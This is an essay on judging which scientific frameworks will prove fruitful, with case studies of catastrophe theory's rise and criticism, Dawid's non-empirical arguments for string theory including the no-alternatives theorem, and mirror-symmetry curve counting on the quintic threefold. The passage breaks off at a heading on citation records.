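Neural networks got one of the 27 chapters in Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook and remained marginal in AI until the 2010s. Most systems now called AI are neural networks trained on very large collections of data. Communications of the ACM describes them as probabilistic but unlike the networks Pearl had in mind. An expert can read an arrow in a Bayesian network as a claim that one thing depends directly on another, and can trace a conclusion back to the evidence for it. The adjustable weights in a neural network have no documented correspondence to particular pieces of knowledge. Pearl has dismissed the newer approach as "just fitting a curve to data", but it has overtaken his own in most of AI.

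The framework is nevertheless still used elsewhere. Pearl went on to study causal reasoning, and epidemiologists now draw networks of the same kind to decide which variables to adjust for when they estimate a treatment's effect from observational data. 5G phones use Gallager's codes to protect the data they send and receive from errors, and the usual decoders for those codes are versions of message passing.

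## Catastrophe theory: early enthusiasm followed by sharp criticism

Researchers who took up Nash equilibrium, information theory and Bayesian networks early benefited from doing so. In the mid-1970s catastrophe theory looked at least as promising. The French mathematician René Thom published the first paper on it in 1968 and a book in 1972. Christopher Zeeman, a mathematician at the University of Warwick, named it and did the most to publicize it. It included a deep theorem about sudden change, and within a few years researchers were applying it to embryos, stock markets, prisons and wars. In 1977 and 1978 the mathematicians Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler attacked these applications. Over the 1980s researchers outside mathematics and the physical sciences used the theory less and less, and the decline was greatest in economics.

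### Seven kinds of sudden change

Thom studied systems that settle where some quantity is smallest, as a ball settles at the bottom of a valley. This quantity, called a potential, V, depends on state variables, such as the ball's position, which adjust quickly, and on control parameters, which change slowly. As the control parameters change, the valleys shift, and sometimes one disappears. A ball in that valley then rolls into another, and this sudden move is called a catastrophe.

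Thom's theorem covers systems with at most four control parameters. Except in special arrangements that the slightest disturbance would destroy, such systems have only seven kinds of point at which the pattern of valleys and peaks changes. Near such a point, a smooth change of coordinates turns V into one of seven standard forms, plus squared terms that play no part in the jump.

| Elementary catastrophe | Controls | State variables | Standard form of V |
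|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 1 | 1 | x³/3 + ax |
| Cusp | 2 | 1 | x⁴/4 + ax²/2 + bx |
| Swallowtail | 3 | 1 | x⁵/5 + ax³/3 + bx²/2 + cx |
| Butterfly | 4 | 1 | x⁶/6 + ax⁴/4 + bx³/3 + cx²/2 + dx |
| Hyperbolic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ + y³ + axy + bx + cy |
| Elliptic umbilic | 3 | 2 | x³ − xy² + a(x² + y²) + bx + cy |
| Parabolic umbilic | 4 | 2 | x²y + y⁴ + ax² + by² + cx + dy |

The list is short because flatter forms need more controls. An ordinary valley floor curves like x². At a point where valleys merge or vanish, the floor is flatter, like x³, x⁴ or a higher power. A small disturbance of x⁴ effectively adds only terms in x, x² and x³, because a constant makes no difference and a smooth change of coordinates can absorb any higher powers. Shifting the origin of x removes the x³ term, leaving two terms and so two controls. By the same count, x⁵ needs three controls, x⁶ four and x⁷ five, so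 x⁷ will not typically occur in a system with four controls.

Rosser (2003) explains in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* that the list of elementary catastrophes grows to eleven with five controls and becomes infinite with more. He credits Bernard Malgrange and John Mather with the rigorous proof, and regards Hassler Whitney, who had found the fold and the cusp by 1955, as the real inventor of the theory.

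The theorem puts no limit on the number of state variables. In *Catastrophe Theory* (*Scientific American*, April 1976), Zeeman pointed out that the state might be that of billions of neurons, all varying at once. With two controls, the graph of their behaviour could still contain nothing more complicated than folds and cusps. Understandably, this excited people who studied brains and societies.

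### The cusp worked through

Zeeman used the cusp more than any other form. Its potential is

V = x⁴/4 + ax²/2 + bx.

The system can rest only where the slope of V is zero, which gives the equilibrium condition

x³ + ax + b = 0.

This equation has either one real solution or three, except on the boundary between the two cases. With three solutions, the outer two are valleys and the middle one is a peak. The number changes where a valley and a peak merge, and there the second derivative, 3x² + a, is also zero. So a = −3x², and putting this into the equilibrium condition gives b = 2x³. Then 4a³ = −108x⁶ and 27b² = 108x⁶, so the boundary is

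4a³ + 27b² = 0.

On a graph of a against b, this curve has two branches that meet in a sharp point, or cusp, at a = b = 0. With a fixed at −3, the boundary lies where 27b² = 108, at b = 2 and b = −2. Suppose b rises slowly from −3 to 3 and then falls back, and that the system stays in its valley for as long as the valley exists.

| b | x as b rises | x as b falls |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
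| −2 | 2 | −1, then a jump to 2 |
| 0 | 1.73 | −1.73 |
| 2 | 1, then a jump to −2 | −2 |
| 3 | −2.10 | −2.10 |

The system jumps at b = 2 when b is rising and at b = −2 when b is falling. Between these values its state depends on its history, an effect called hysteresis. If a is positive, there is only one valley for every b, and the state changes smoothly.

The hysteresis comes from assuming that the system stays in its valley. A system that always moved to the deeper valley would jump at b = 0 in both directions. Water ordinarily boils and condenses at the same temperature, so Zeeman had to add this rule, known as Maxwell's convention, to make the cusp describe it. Thom's theorem does not determine which rule a system follows, so the modeller has to learn that from another source.

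The interval with two valleys also becomes eight times as wide when the distance from the tip quadruples. At a = −3 it runs from −2 to 2, a width of 4, and at a = −12 it runs from −16 to 16, a width of 32. A smooth change of coordinates distorts these numbers, but the eightfold rule still holds close to the tip.

### Dogs, stock markets and prisons

Zeeman's best-known model concerned aggression in dogs. Konrad Lorenz, who studied animal behaviour, had proposed that a dog shows rage by opening its mouth and baring its teeth, and fear by flattening its ears. Zeeman took rage and fear as the two controls and placed behaviour on a single scale from retreat to attack. He assumed that a dog both enraged and frightened will either attack or flee, and is least likely to do something neutral. He represented this with a cusp. If an enraged dog becomes steadily more afraid, it should go on attacking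 for a while and then suddenly flee. If a frightened dog becomes steadily angrier, it should go on cowering for a while and then suddenly attack.

Zeeman gave no measurements of dogs. He described the model as "phenomenological" and wrote that it did not yet explain the behaviour. To explain it, he would have needed to identify what holds the dog's state in a valley. He suggested that the mechanism lay in the brain, but acknowledged that brains have repeating cycles of activity as well as resting states, and that nobody yet had rules for jumps between cycles.

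Zeeman's stock-market model dates from 1974, and Rosser calls it the earliest published application of catastrophe theory in economics. The state variable was the rate at which share prices rise or fall. In the 1976 version, the controls were the excess demand for shares and the proportion of the market held by speculators. A fall in demand could tip a rising market into a crash, which would be worse if speculators held more of the market. The cusp alone would also allow a sudden jump back up, which rarely happens. Zeeman therefore added a feedback in which falling prices drive speculators away, so that the market can recover smoothly, but he again offered no data.

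The study of prison disturbances did use data, from Gartree prison in England in 1972. Zeeman measured "alienation" by adding punishments to segregations, and "tension" by adding sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits. He then fitted cusp surfaces to data points already on record. The theory did not require these records to be the control variables, and adding up different ones would have given a different result. Rosser, generally a defender of the theory, accepts most of the criticism of this study.

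In a model of war, the controls are the threat to a nation and the cost of fighting. When both are high, the public divides into hawks and doves, and the government follows whichever side gives it more support. The cusp has no stable middle position, so it rules out negotiation. For cases where a compromise emerges, Zeeman replaced the cusp with the butterfly, which allows a third stable position. Because a modeller could choose the catastrophe after seeing how a crisis ended, no outcome could count against the approach.

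Catastrophe theory had a firmer basis in physical examples. Zeeman demonstrated the cusp with a cardboard disc held by two rubber bands. As one moves the end of a band, the disc turns smoothly and then suddenly swings over. The potential in this case is the energy stored in the rubber. Leonhard Euler had studied beams under compression in the eighteenth century, and the energy of such a beam also produces a cusp when the beam buckles.

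### The critics and the replies

The press covered catastrophe theory extensively before the main critique appeared. *Science News* ran an early feature, "Catastrophe Theory", in 1974. The tone had changed by 1977, when Gina Kolata interviewed several experts for a *Science* article titled "The Emperor Has No Clothes".

Sussmann was already publishing doubts in 1976, when he declared his "Popperian" bias in *Catastrophe Theory*, a preliminary study for a philosophy of science conference. He meant that he expected a scientific theory to risk refutation. His critique with Zahler circulated widely as a preprint from February 1977, according to *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*. It appeared in the journal *Synthese* in 1978 as *Catastrophe theory as applied to the social and biological sciences*, which runs to a hundred pages.

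*A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978), a shorter version of the critique, states the central charge most plainly. Using the war model as their example, Sussmann and Zahler argued that the catastrophes are supposed to account for real behaviour but only restate the fact that discontinuities exist.

Other objections concerned the theorem's conditions. It applies only to systems that have a potential, and many do not. The numbers of foxes and rabbits, for example, may rise and fall in an endless cycle. A system with a potential cannot do this, because its state always moves downhill on the potential, like a rolling ball, and never returns to where it started. Any system with a single state variable has a potential, because one can integrate its rate of change with respect to that variable. A modeller who describes a dog or a market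 by one number is therefore guaranteed a potential, but has assumed that one number is enough.

Another problem was whether time could serve as one of the controls. Guckenheimer (1973) emphasised in a review of Thom's book that it cannot. Yet in 1976 Zeeman still justified the limit of four controls partly on the grounds that the world has three dimensions of space and one of time. Thom answered in 1983 that one can embed an elementary catastrophe in a larger system that includes time, though Rosser thinks it would be very difficult in practice to show that the embedding is legitimate.

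The critics were wrong on some points. They claimed that one can fit any surface to a set of points, so an estimate from a small region can never confirm the overall shape. Rosser replies that this would rule out testing any curved relationship in economics. The critics also called the stock-market model unscientific because its trend-following traders did not have rational expectations. Many economists in 1977 would have agreed, but the objection looks weaker now. In 1986 Fischer Black, president of the American Finance Association, argued that uninformed "noise traders" might matter, and on 19 October 1987 the main American share index fell by 22 per cent. Models in which some traders follow trends and others follow underlying value are now common.

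Replies appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in 1977, including *In support of catastrophe theory* by the physicist Michael Berry, who had used the theory successfully in optics. Zeeman had already conceded part of the critics' case in 1976, when he wrote that only experimental tests over the coming decade would show the method's true worth. In 1980 *Behavioral Science* published a defence by Terence Oliva and Christel Capdeville, from which Rosser took his subtitle about the baby and the bathwater. The mathematician Stephen Smale, who belonged to neither side but had been in close contact with Thom and Zeeman, reviewed Zeeman's collected papers in 1978 and was unimpressed by their claims about the social sciences.

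The dispute also divided the theory's two founders. In 1983 Thom accepted that criticism of the models' practical inadequacy was "in essence well founded". He defended catastrophe theory as a way of understanding reality and classifying analogous situations, not as a source of quantitative models. This defence is hard to refute, but it gives up the quantitative modelling that had attracted most users.

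### What lasted

Mathematicians never lost interest in catastrophe theory, which is now part of singularity theory, the study of points where smooth maps and functions fold or degenerate. Vladimir Arnold and his colleagues took the classification much further than Thom had. In physics, before the controversy began, Berry had predicted new results about fluid flow and about caustics, the bright lines that form where a curved surface focuses light, and confirmed them by experiment. Sussmann and Zahler themselves accepted uses in physics and engineering, such as structural mechanics, where the modeller can derive the potential from physical laws.

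Economics is harder to summarise. In 1979 Hal Varian used a cusp to distinguish short recessions from long depressions, with wealth as the control variable that determines whether sudden collapses can occur. In 1986 two economists fitted a cusp to American inflation and unemployment from 1957 to 1983, and placed its tip where unemployment and expected inflation were both about 7 per cent. They relied on statistical methods that Loren Cobb had published from 1978 onwards, which the critics seem not to have known. Rosser thinks economists abandoned too much of the theory, but by 2003 he could find hardly any papers from the previous decade in leading economics journals that mentioned it.

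His own examples partly weaken his case. The stock-market model has regained some respect, but most of the newer models keep its two kinds of trader and drop the cusp. So the lasting idea was an economic hypothesis, which Zeeman could have stated without Thom's theorem. *Catastrophe models and the expansion method* (Casetti, 1997) traces many of the negative reactions to overly simple applications that were unsuited to statistical estimation. That explains part of the decline, but it doesn't show that better estimates would have taught researchers much about economies.

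### Could a judge in 1975 have told?

Most of the early indicators of fruitfulness were present in 1975. Catastrophe theory had a general and surprising theorem, and it reproduced known results, including Euler's buckling beam and van der Waals's equation for liquids and gases. Uptake was fast, and supporters claimed the theory had no serious rival as a method for studying sudden changes in biology and the social sciences. Unification seemed the most impressive sign. Jones (1975) wrote in *The Application of Catastrophe Theory to Ecological Systems* that many seemingly dissimilar phenomena could be related to a common underlying topological structure.

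Two signs of fruitfulness were weak. Cusps were easy to draw, but there was no accepted method for estimating one from data. Novel predictions had succeeded in optics and almost nowhere else, although Zeeman reported in 1976 that recent experiments on embryos appeared to confirm some of his predictions.

A judge could have told real unification from apparent unification by asking what the framework added in each new field. The unification was real in a field if the framework added a constraint that people there could check and did not already have. If it only redescribed what they already knew, the resemblance to other fields might have come from the modeller's choice of picture. Each field has to be checked separately, as with the conditions of Shannon's coding theorem, which fit telephone lines but not psychology.

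Caustics pass this test. The controls are the three coordinates of a point in space, so nobody has to choose them, and the potential comes from the principle that governs the paths of light. According to the table of elementary catastrophes, a stable caustic in space can have only smooth sheets (folds), sharp edges (cusps) and three kinds of special point, the swallowtail and two of the umbilics. Finding a fourth kind that survived small disturbances would show that the theory did not apply.

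Zeeman's dog model fails because the two extreme behaviours it produces are the ones he put in, joined by a surface. The cusp does imply something more definite: near its tip, it becomes eight times as wide when the distance from the tip is four times as great. But testing this requires a scale for rage and fear on which "four times as far" means something, and the dog's ears and teeth give at best a ranking of each.

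A related model of fish that guard nests on coral reefs comes closer to passing. A fish driven back towards its nest turns to fight at one distance from it, and a fish chasing an intruder outwards gives up at another. Zeeman predicted that the first distance is smaller. An observer could check this by measuring both distances, but any account in which fish tend to continue what they are doing implies the same thing, so a positive result would be weak evidence for the cusp.

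The information needed for these verdicts was in print by 1975. Thom's theorem explicitly required a potential, Guckenheimer had raised the problem of time, and it was plain that the social modellers had chosen the controls themselves. A careful judge would have recommended pursuing the mathematics and the physics and told social scientists to wait for measurements, and that advice would have been broadly right.

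The same judge would also have made some mistakes. By this test the stock-market model was mere redescription, yet it contained an idea about traders that economists later needed. Nash equilibrium would also have failed when it was first applied to Cournot's duopoly, because it gave the outputs economists already had. When a framework fails the test in one field, it is reasonable to ask for a constraint there, but not to forbid further work.

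Ecologists later supplied the constraints themselves. In 1978 Jones, Donald Ludwig and C. S. Holling published a model of outbreaks of the spruce budworm, a forest insect, based on predator-prey dynamics. In 1986 Carl Walters used a fold model of Great Lakes trout to study how to keep catches high without collapsing the population. Rosser cites this work against the claim that catastrophe theory had no practical use. Many later ecological models have the same folds and cusps, though ecologists often don't mention catastrophe theory by name.

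## String theory: the argument that a theory can be assessed before testing

Critics of catastrophe theory could check its claims against observations in one field after another, but nobody can yet do this for string theory, which physicists have pursued since the 1970s as a possible account of all the forces of nature. Richard Dawid, a physicist turned philosopher, argues that physicists can still have good grounds for trusting it. If he is right, some early indicators are better evidence than the usual view allows.

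### A theory of the strong force that became a theory of gravity

General relativity describes gravity, and the Standard Model of particle physics describes the other three known forces: electromagnetism, the weak force behind radioactive decay, and the strong force that holds atomic nuclei together. When physicists apply the Standard Model's methods to gravity, they get infinite answers that they cannot remove. String theory replaces point-like particles with tiny one-dimensional strings, whose different vibrations appear to us as different particles. The theory is consistent only in ten dimensions, and we observe four, so the other six must be curled up too tightly to see.

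String theory began in 1968 as a theory of the strong force, but quantum chromodynamics, now part of the Standard Model, soon replaced it. String theory's equations also implied a graviton, the hypothetical carrier of gravity, and in 1974 Joël Scherk and John Schwarz proposed using the theory to unify all four forces. Interest grew quickly after 1984, when Schwarz and Michael Green showed how to remove certain inconsistencies. Cabrera's *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* traces this history and lists the problems that both sides acknowledge. Direct tests need energies far beyond those of any particle accelerator. Physicists had also hoped to derive particle masses and charges from string theory, since the Standard Model takes them from measurement. But the theory seems to have about 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions, each with a different arrangement of the hidden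 dimensions, and nobody knows which of them describes our universe.

Someone assessing string theory in 1989, five years after Green and Schwarz's paper, would have seen several early signs of fruitfulness. The theory included gravity, which its inventors had not been trying to explain. Physicists had taken it up quickly, and no other theory seemed able to unify all four forces. But string theory had produced no successful novel prediction about nature, and it still hasn't, so nobody can yet say whether these signs correctly indicated that it would be fruitful for physics.

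### Dawid's three arguments

Dawid's 2013 book *String Theory and the Scientific Method* examines why so many physicists trust a theory they cannot test. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (Dawid 2017) restates the three arguments he found.

- **No alternatives.** Scientists have looked hard, for a long time, for another theory that solves the same problem, and have not found one.
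- **Unexpected explanation.** The theory turns out to explain things that its authors did not build it to explain. For string theory these include the graviton and the laws governing the entropy of black holes.
- **Success of similar theories.** Earlier theories in the same field that had these features usually passed their tests when experimenters could finally carry them out. Dawid calls this the meta-inductive argument.

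Dawid claims that these observations raise the probability that a theory is viable. A theory is viable up to a certain energy, for example, if its predictions agree with all the data that anyone could collect up to that energy. He speaks of viability rather than truth because physicists already know that some very successful theories are not strictly true. The Standard Model, for instance, leaves out gravity.

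Dawid argues that all three observations support the hypothesis that very few possible theories fit the data. He uses this to explain why physicists' failure to find a rival counts in string theory's favour, even though string theory does not predict that failure. A search for rivals will tend to fail if there are few to find. And if few theories usually fit the data in a field, the one physicists find will often be right.

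Unexpected explanation is more likely when few theories are possible. Suppose a field has 30 open problems and only three possible theories, which together solve all of them. Each theory solves ten problems on average, so one built for a single problem will probably solve others. If there were 300 possible theories, each solving one problem, a theory would never solve a problem it wasn't built for.

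Dawid accepts that none of the arguments is strong alone. Physicists may have missed rival theories. The problems may be connected for reasons unrelated to the theory that solves them. A good record for earlier theories proves little about a new theory unless the new one resembles them. However, the arguments can support one another. If physicists were poor at finding rivals, a run of successful predictions would be hard to explain. He thinks string theory needs all three arguments, since it is much harder to understand than its predecessors. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) applies the same scheme to the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, and repeats the requirement that at least two of the arguments hold at once.

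Dawid's best example is the Higgs mechanism, which gives particles their mass. From the 1980s, particle physicists were confident that some version of it must be right because nothing else fitted the data, though they were not confident in any detailed model of it. Experimenters at the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012.

### The no-alternatives theorem

In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) turned the first argument into a theorem. Let T be the statement that a theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. Let F be the statement that scientists have searched for a rival and found none. A rival is a distinct theory that meets the same theoretical requirements, fits the existing data and makes different predictions about future experiments. Changing the value of one parameter does not produce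 a rival.

The theorem makes five assumptions about the number of rivals and the difficulty of finding them. Difficulty includes the searchers' skill and resources.

1. For someone who already knows how many rivals exist, the failure of the search carries no further information about T.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of rivals.
3. A larger number of rivals never makes a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
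4. A larger number of rivals never makes T more likely.
5. For at least two possible numbers of rivals, the smaller number makes both T and a failed search strictly more likely.

It follows that P(T | F) > P(T), so the failed search raises the probability that the theory is adequate. To see why, let yₖ be the probability that there are k rivals. Let tₖ be the probability of T in that case, and fₖ the probability of a failed search, averaged over levels of difficulty. Then

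P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) = Σ yᵢyₖ(tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢ − fₖ),

where the sum runs over all pairs with i smaller than k. Assumptions 3 and 4 ensure that neither bracket is ever negative, and assumption 5 makes at least one term positive. The result survives if there may be infinitely many rivals, as long as one is not certain of it.

Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a theory has no rivals and an 80 per cent chance that it has nine, all equally good. With no rivals, the theory is certainly adequate, and with nine, its chance of being adequate is one in ten. The initial probability that it is adequate is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. Suppose also that searchers would miss all nine rivals a quarter of the time. The probability of a failed search is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. After a failed search, the probability that there are no rivals is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, and the probability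 that the theory is adequate rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

If searchers would miss rival theories 90 per cent of the time, the theory's probability reaches only 0.30. This result depends just as much on the starting belief about rivals.

| Initial chance of no rival | Chance that searchers miss nine rivals | Theory before the search | Theory after a failed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.55 |
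| 20% | 90% | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 1% | 25% | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Dawid and colleagues recognise that a failed search is also evidence that the problem is too hard for present-day science. The 25 per cent in the first row of the table could arise if the problem has a 20 per cent chance of being hard, and searchers miss the rivals 85 per cent of the time when it is hard and 10 per cent of the time when it is easier. A failed search then raises the probability that the problem is hard from 0.20 to 0.44, a factor of 2.2, which is slightly more than the theory itself gains.

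Critics dispute how hard physicists have looked for alternatives to string theory. The physicist Lee Smolin blames the shortage of alternatives on groupthink and on young researchers' need to build careers. If he is right, string theory is closer to the second row than the first, and the lack of alternatives is almost no evidence for it.

### Objections and replies

Ellis and Silk (2014), in *Defend the integrity of physics*, accused Dawid and some string theorists of "moving the goalposts". They insisted that a theory's supporters must be able to say what evidence would make them abandon it. They suggested that journals might classify speculative work as mathematics, and called for a conference, which took place in Munich in December 2015. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, his contribution to that meeting, attributes part of the quarrel to the word "confirm".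 Philosophers who use probability theory say that evidence confirms a theory if it raises the theory's probability at all, while physicists use the word for theories that experiment has established. Rovelli writes that some string theorists were delighted to hear that their theory had plenty of confirmation.

Dawid replies that he never meant confirmation in the physicists' sense. He accepts that no scientific theory has ever been settled without experiment, and he restricts his arguments to theories that should yield testable predictions once physicists understand them well enough. This answers the charge that he wants to abolish testing. But he gives no deadline by which string theory must produce such predictions, so Ellis and Silk's question about what would lead supporters to give up the theory remains open.

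Rovelli, who works on a different theory, loop quantum gravity, also points out that its supporters consider it the only option too. Each side reaches this conclusion from its own assumptions about what a theory of quantum gravity must do. Dawid does not count loop quantum gravity as a rival because it does not try to unify all four forces. Ellis and Silk answer that there may be no such unified theory, since gravity may differ in kind from the other forces.

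This objection applies to the calculation above, which assumed that a theory with no rivals must be right. That holds only if the requirements that define a rival are correct. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that they are, all the probabilities for the theory are halved, and the rise from 0.28 to 0.55 becomes a rise from 0.14 to about 0.28. The theorem still holds, but a physicist who adds requirements until only one theory meets them has gained nothing unless there is independent reason to believe the requirements. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) observes that cautious scientists usually claim only that a theory is the best available, and argues that active competitors strengthen that judgement. This also fits the theorem, since people who work on rivals reduce the chance of missing one.

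Philosophers have concentrated on the starting probabilities. Vasudev Menon (2019), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the argument makes a significant difference only if one chooses them implausibly. In the last row of the table, for example, someone who initially sees only a 1 per cent chance that there is no rival hardly changes their view. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the necessary starting beliefs are reasonable in a field with a successful record. Van Basshuysen (2015) argues that the theorem cannot persuade an empiricist who did not already accept this kind of evidence. Anyone who thinks that the number of rivals has no bearing on a theory's chances will reject assumption 5 as applied here, and the proof gives them no reason to accept it.

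Dawid's case therefore depends mainly on the record of earlier theories, and his evidence there is thin. The Standard Model and the Higgs mechanism were successes. Ellis and Silk list failures, including SU(5), an elegant unified theory of the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces that experiments nevertheless ruled out. Many theorists also expected the Large Hadron Collider to find supersymmetric particles, heavier partners of the known ones, but it has not. To estimate how often such confidence is justified, one would have to count every theory that seemed to have no alternative, including those that physicists have forgotten, and nobody in this debate has done so.

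Rovelli adds that string theorists have made false predictions, including a negative cosmological constant, small black holes at the collider and low-energy supersymmetry. Peter Woit, another critic, by contrast complains in Nautilus' *Is it time to embrace unverified theories* that string theory predicts nothing observable. Both criticisms are partly right, because physicists obtained the false predictions by adding assumptions that the theory does not require.

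How much a failed prediction counts against a theory therefore depends on how strongly the theory favoured it. Suppose supersymmetric particles at the collider's energies had a 5 per cent chance of existing if string theory is wrong. If string theory made them 50 per cent likely, their absence roughly halves the theory's odds. If it made them only 10 per cent likely, the odds fall by about 5 per cent. Rovelli thinks the failure to find them lowers string theory's credibility dramatically, but he does not show that the theory made them likely enough to justify that conclusion.

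### Reasons to work on a theory

Cabrera thinks that both sides confuse whether a theory deserves belief with whether it deserves pursuit. Dawid writes that string theorists have a high degree of trust in their theory, which could mean that they believe it or that they consider it well worth working on. Woit also confuses the two when he concludes from the theory's lack of predictions that physicists should give it up.

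Cabrera recasts each of Dawid's arguments as a reason to pursue a theory. If a theory is the only available way to explain something, it is worth working on even if it has serious problems. This is still true if there are one or two alternatives, so loop quantum gravity is no longer a problem for the argument. Arguing from a theory's similarity to earlier successes is ordinary reasoning by analogy, which scientists often use to decide what to try. Unexpected explanations are a reason to pursue a theory because explaining many things is one of the goals of science.

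Cabrera rejects the objection that the two questions are the same because a theory is only worth pursuing if it has a reasonable chance of being true, say 10 or 20 per cent. He argues that general relativity and quantum theory contradict each other in their present forms, so the probability that both are true is zero, yet it is sensible to pursue both. Scientists also want more from a theory than probability. If Newton's theory of gravity implies the laws of Kepler and Galileo, it cannot be more probable than those laws taken together, but scientists prefer it because it covers more.

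Dawid had already argued against this in his 2017 article. He agrees that a physicist can have purely practical reasons to choose a theory, such as job prospects or ease of development. But these reasons often conflict, and they settle the choice only if the competing theories are about equally promising. A strong commitment to one theory therefore requires some reason to think it viable. He also thinks that when a test may be more than a generation away, knowing that a theory is probably right is valuable in itself.

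Cabrera's proposal fits the evidence better, because a theory can deserve work at 0.30 as well as at 0.55. But it doesn't settle how many people should do that work, which is much of what the physicists disagree about. Smolin grants that string theory is worth studying and objects to how much attention it gets. According to *Constraints and Divergent Assessments of Fertility in Non-empirical Physics*, the two sides largely agree on string theory's features and on the standards for assessing it, and Woit's complaint is about pursuing it to the exclusion of other approaches. Using the lack of alternatives as a reason to pursue string theory may draw still more attention to it. If that reason persuades most physicists to work on string theory, fewer will look for rivals, and each further year without a rival will be weaker evidence for the theory.

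### Counting curves on the quintic threefold

String theory has already been fruitful in mathematics. The best-known example concerns a very old kind of problem, counting the curves that meet some condition. Clader, in *Curve-Counting and Mirror Symmetry*, gives a simple case that the ancient Greeks could answer, which is that exactly one conic passes through five typical points in a plane. A much harder question concerns the quintic threefold, the set of solutions to a fifth-degree equation such as

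x₁⁵ + x₂⁵ + x₃⁵ + x₄⁵ + x₅⁵ = 0,

where the variables are complex numbers and proportional solutions count as one point. This shape has six ordinary dimensions, the number that string theory needs to hide.

Mathematicians wanted to know how many rational curves of each degree lie on a typical quintic. Rational curves are those that polynomials in a single variable can trace out. In the nineteenth century Hermann Schubert found 2,875 straight lines, the curves of degree one. In 1986 Sheldon Katz found 609,250 conics, the curves of degree two. Counting the curves of degree three was much harder.

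In the late 1980s physicists noticed that strings behave in the same way on certain pairs of quite different shapes, now called mirror pairs. In 1991 Philip Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa, Paul Green and Linda Parkes used this to count curves. They calculated a coupling, K, which measures how strongly three particles interact. On the quintic, strings can wrap around curves, and every curve contributes to K:

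K = 5 + Σ n_d d³ q^d / (1 − q^d),

where n_d is the number of curves of degree d and q depends on the size of the quintic. On the mirror shape, strings make no such contributions, and K comes from integrals that depend on one parameter, z.

1. One integral gives y₀ = 1 + 120z + 113,400z² + …, in which the coefficient of zⁿ is (5n)!/(n!)⁵.
2. Another gives y₁ = y₀ log z + 770z + ….
3. The two descriptions match if q = exp(y₁/y₀) = z + 770z² + ….
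4. The coupling is then K = 5/[(1 − 3,125z) y₀²] × [(q/z)(dz/dq)]³.

The first term is easy to check by hand. Up to the first power of q, the factor 1/(1 − 3,125z) is 1 + 3,125q, the factor 1/y₀² is 1 − 240q, and the cube is 1 − 2,310q. So K begins 5 + 5(3,125 − 240 − 2,310)q, or 5 + 2,875q, which gives Schubert's number of lines. The next terms are 4,876,875q² and 8,564,575,000q³. In the formula for the quintic, the coefficient of q² is n₁ + 8n₂, which gives Katz's 609,250. The coefficient of q³ is n₁ + 27n₃, so

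n₃ = (8,564,575,000 − 2,875)/27 = 317,206,375.

Two Norwegian mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, had calculated the same number using established geometric methods and a computer program, and got 2,682,549,425. Mathematicians had good reason to side with them, because the physicists' method relied on an equivalence that nobody had proved. David Morrison, one of the first mathematicians to study the matching numbers, recalled that the correspondence "looked totally outrageous", according to Globeistan's *Mathematicians explore mirror link between two geometric worlds*. Later in 1991, Ellingsrud and Strømme found an error in their program, and the corrected version gave 317,206,375.

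Alexander Givental, and independently Bong Lian, Kefeng Liu and Shing-Tung Yau, proved the general formula in the second half of the 1990s. Mirror symmetry is now a large field of mathematics with many other examples. *Enumerative geometry of the mirror quintic* (2022), for instance, reverses the original problem by counting curves on the mirror shape.

Few frameworks have a better example of novel prediction. The physicists had not used the number in building their theory, others could check it exactly, and the first check seemed to refute it. The prediction also passes the test that most social applications of catastrophe theory failed, because it gave mathematicians an answer they did not already have. But it was a prediction about an equation, and 317,206,375 would be the right answer whether or not particles are made of strings. The agreement therefore supports only the physicists' reasoning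 about these shapes, which a wrong answer would have cast doubt on.

The philosopher Dean Rickles argues that if a physical theory leads to important new mathematics, this should raise our confidence in the theory. Dawid disagrees, although he is looking for this sort of support. He says the argument needs a hypothesis that both predicts mathematical fertility and makes the theory more likely to be viable. He considers the idea that mathematics grows out of theories that describe a complex world. But a theory of an even more complicated world might produce more mathematics, as the study of spaces with many dimensions did in the nineteenth century, when nobody thought them physically realistic. Cabrera counts this kind of fertility as a reason to keep working on string theory, which seems right, particularly for mathematicians.

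Someone assessing string theory in 1989 could not have known about the prediction, which came two years later. Using only what was known then, they could have recommended the theory for its physics and been right about its value for mathematics largely by luck.

### Where the dispute stands

Dawid's *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence* describes how string theorists have changed their public position. In the 1990s they were confident that the theory was right and that they would soon understand it fully. Physicists from competing programmes attacked this confidence in the early 2000s, and progress towards a complete theory has since slowed. Most string theorists now avoid suggesting that they judge their theory by special standards, and they justify their work by saying that it is worth pursuing, which is close to the position Cabrera recommended.

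Dawid still defends the stronger claim. He accepts that the hopes of the late 1990s were too optimistic, but thinks the arguments for the theory's viability look no weaker than they did 25 years ago. The longer search for a rival counts slightly in its favour. The discovery that the theory has a vast number of solutions counts against it, as does the absence of supersymmetric particles at the Large Hadron Collider. Dawid's scheme gives no way to weigh these considerations against each other, so physicists who agree on all the facts can still reach opposite conclusions.

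Some historians and philosophers worry about how people will use the scheme. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) warns that the scheme's apparent objectivity will attract string theorists who want to justify their theory's dominance. Direct tests of string theory still require energies that no planned accelerator will reach.

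## Citation records: how often recognition comes late and whether it can be forecast

Nash equilibrium and Gallager's codes both took decades to come into wide use, but two famous cases cannot show how common such delays are. Citation databases cover millions of papers, most of them forgotten, and researchers have used them to count the delays and test whether anyone could have forecast them.

### How rare late recognition is

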